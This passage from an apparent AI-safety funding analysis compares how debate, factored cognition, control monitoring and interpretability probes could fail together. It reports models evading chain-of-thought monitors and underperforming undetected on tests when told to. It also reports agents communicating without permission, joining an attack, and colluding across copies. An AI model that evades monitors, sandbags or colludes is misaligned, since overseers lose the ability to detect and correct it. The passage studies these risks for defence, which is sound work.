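If debate is also too expensive for developers, every figure in the debate column rises by one. With all the corrections, factored cognition shares four of the five failure modes that Dung and Mai clearly assign to debate. The exception is a jump in capabilities, which they think amplification can withstand because a person splits the tasks. That protection would disappear if a model split them, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Factored cognition may therefore be a much weaker backup for debate than the original table suggests.

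### Where control fits

Dung and Mai left out control because they considered only methods that make a system safe through its training or design. They regard monitoring and similar measures as promising for defence in depth because these measures differ so much from those methods. Their seven questions apply to control too, but the answers that follow are not theirs.

Control is designed for models that may be deceptive, so early deception is no reason for it to fail. Dangerous generalisation and emergent misalignment also matter less, at least in the model being monitored, though they could still affect the AI systems that monitor it. Like debate, control is vulnerable to collusion and to a large gap in ability, because a very capable system might outwit its monitors or get them to cooperate. It also has a safety tax. Control needs judging to be easier than doing for some harms but not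 others. A monitor can recognise an escape without understanding an agent's work, but recognising sabotaged research may be as hard for a monitor as for the judge of a debate.

On these answers, control overlaps least with representation engineering, because neither of the ways that method could fail would directly defeat control. The overlap is larger when a developer uses probes as monitors, because a model that learned to hide deception from a probe would then weaken both interpretability and control.

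### Models that make the same mistakes

Debate, factored cognition and control all use AI systems to check other AI systems, so it matters how often different models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

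where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Goel and colleagues did not test debate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. In the dam case, the system that wrote the report, its opponent in a debate and the monitor might all believe that the two sensors have separate power supplies.

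*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges how both studies measured correlation. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. When the researchers allowed for some questions being hard for every model, the extra agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they found that this correction can hide a real problem. When they compared only OpenAI's models with each other, the correlation almost vanished, because the calculation treated mistakes that all the models made as a sign that the questions were hard. The correlation reappeared when they added models from other companies.

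The reason safeguards fail together doesn't change the total risk, but it does affect which remedy to choose. If the shared errors come from similar training, using a model from another company should help. If the question is hard for every model, developers need better evidence or a different kind of check.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives some support for using different kinds of check. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and both missed the same action in 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. An AI judge and a set of fixed rules failed almost independently, though nobody was adapting their attacks to get past either.

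### Copies that are not independent

Copies of one model share even more mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. If N forecasters have errors with correlation r, they are worth as much as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

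independent ones. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more could not bring the figure above 1.43. Across four different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten forecasters with that correlation would count as about 2.2.

This is a problem for factored cognition, which relies on repeated checks to remove errors. In the earlier example of 100 checks, a majority vote among three independent workers raised the chance that every check was right from 37 to 97 per cent. With three copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.70, the chance is 49 per cent at best. The correlation may be lower on simple checks, because Begin and colleagues used mostly small models and questions about common misconceptions, on which copies are especially likely to agree.

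Some of the similarity comes from training models to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one small model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Begin and colleagues also found an easy partial remedy. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject specialist, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Copies may also cooperate deliberately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated without permission in July. It also reports that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

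Debate relies on each debater caring more about winning than about helping the other. That assumption is less safe if agents will put their own tasks at risk for a group. This does not show that two debaters would collude, since the agents had a common aim and debaters compete for a reward. Factored cognition has no rivalry to discourage collusion, but each worker knows little about the overall question, so a dishonest worker has less idea of how to mislead the overseer. That protection fails if the workers can communicate. Control has a similar problem when copies of the untrusted model monitor each other.

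Interpretability is the least exposed of the four programmes to collusion, because a probe has no aims of its own. A funder worried about collusion has good reason to pay for probes that monitor the debaters or workers for signs of it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers could lose this opportunity by changing how they reward models in training, or by adopting designs in which models no longer reason in words.

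Models already show signs of becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation, which describes the change as a "substantial decrease".

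Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The results show that Astra can evade monitoring when told to, but not that it does so in ordinary use. That ability is still a concern for control, which has to work even when a model is trying to evade it.

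The programmes depend on readable reasoning to different degrees. Control depends on it most, at least as OpenAI practises it, though monitors can also check a model's actions. Debate and factored cognition need the model to write arguments or sub-answers for others to read. They can work without access to the model's private reasoning, but that access would help developers notice a debater holding back an argument or a worker slanting an answer. Interpretability depends on readable reasoning least, because it uses the model's activations.

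Less readable reasoning therefore makes interpretability more valuable. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning misses 10 per cent of sabotage attempts, a probe misses 30 per cent, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 3 per cent. A grant that cut the probe's misses from 30 to 20 per cent would lower the combined figure by 1 percentage point, to 2 per cent. If the monitor missed 40 per cent, the same grant would lower the combined figure by 4 points, from 12 per cent to 8. OpenAI similarly concludes from the tests on Astra that auditing needs methods that go beyond a model's written reasoning.

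### Safeguards that developers drop together

A company that fears losing to a competitor may drop all its expensive safeguards at the same time. Factored cognition is the most exposed to this because it needs many separate checks. Debate is less exposed if developers use it only in training. Control falls in between, since companies can keep basic monitoring while cutting slower reviews. Interpretability probes cost so little that a company has little reason to remove them.

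Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that competition leads a company to drop every expensive method. If the company relies on two such methods, and each independently fails 10 per cent of the time when in use, there is a 50.5 per cent chance that it has no working method. Replacing one of them with a cheap probe that the company always keeps would lower that chance to 22 per cent, even if the probe independently fails 40 per cent of the time.

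A law or a serious incident could make several expensive methods acceptable to developers at once. Dung and Mai consider political action central for this reason. Work that makes developers more willing to pay for safety would make factored cognition, debate and control all more valuable, so a funder who supports any of them should also compare its next grant with funding that work.

### From judgements to measurements

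Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their table of failure modes doesn't measure how correlated the methods' failures are. Counting shared entries treats every failure mode as equally likely. Two methods that share a single failure mode with a 20 per cent chance of occurring are more likely to fail together than two that share five, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, because the chance that at least one of those five occurs is about 5 per cent.

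The same label can also cover different problems. In debate, dangerous generalisation means that a model is honest in debates but not elsewhere, while in representation engineering it means that a model learns to hide its deception better. A model could have one problem without the other. Methods that look different can also be alike. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but a later study found that the two work in much the same way. Goel and colleagues suggest that grant-makers could use measures of similarity to check whether the research approaches they fund are as different as they seem.

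A funder could measure how correlated the programmes' failures are by testing all four on the same cases. One team would prepare AI-written research reports, some sound, some with honest mistakes and some with deliberate sabotage by models trained to deceive. Other teams would check each report using factored cognition, debate, probes and a control monitor, without seeing each other's results. The researchers would record which methods missed each flaw. They could then calculate the correlation between each pair of methods' misses, and the share of flaws that all four missed.

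If each method missed about 10 per cent of the flaws, 100 flawed reports would probably be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a correlation of 0.11, the break-even point in the earlier example, would take about 800. Human judges for factored cognition and debate would cost about $130,000 for 800 reports, assuming two-level arguments, Ought's rate of judgements and the same wage of $50 an hour. Preparing the reports would probably cost much more.

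The researchers should report the correlation with and without adjusting for difficulty, and should use models from several companies, because Jo and colleagues showed how much these choices matter. They should also pay a separate team to look for flaws that get past all four methods. A scheming model would look for exactly those cases, so an average over ordinary mistakes could make the combined protection seem much better than it is.

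The experiment could not show what would happen after a large jump in capabilities, or whether companies would keep paying for the safeguards. Evidence on spending would have to come from the companies' own records, which could show whether they have cut or delayed several safety measures at once when a release was late.
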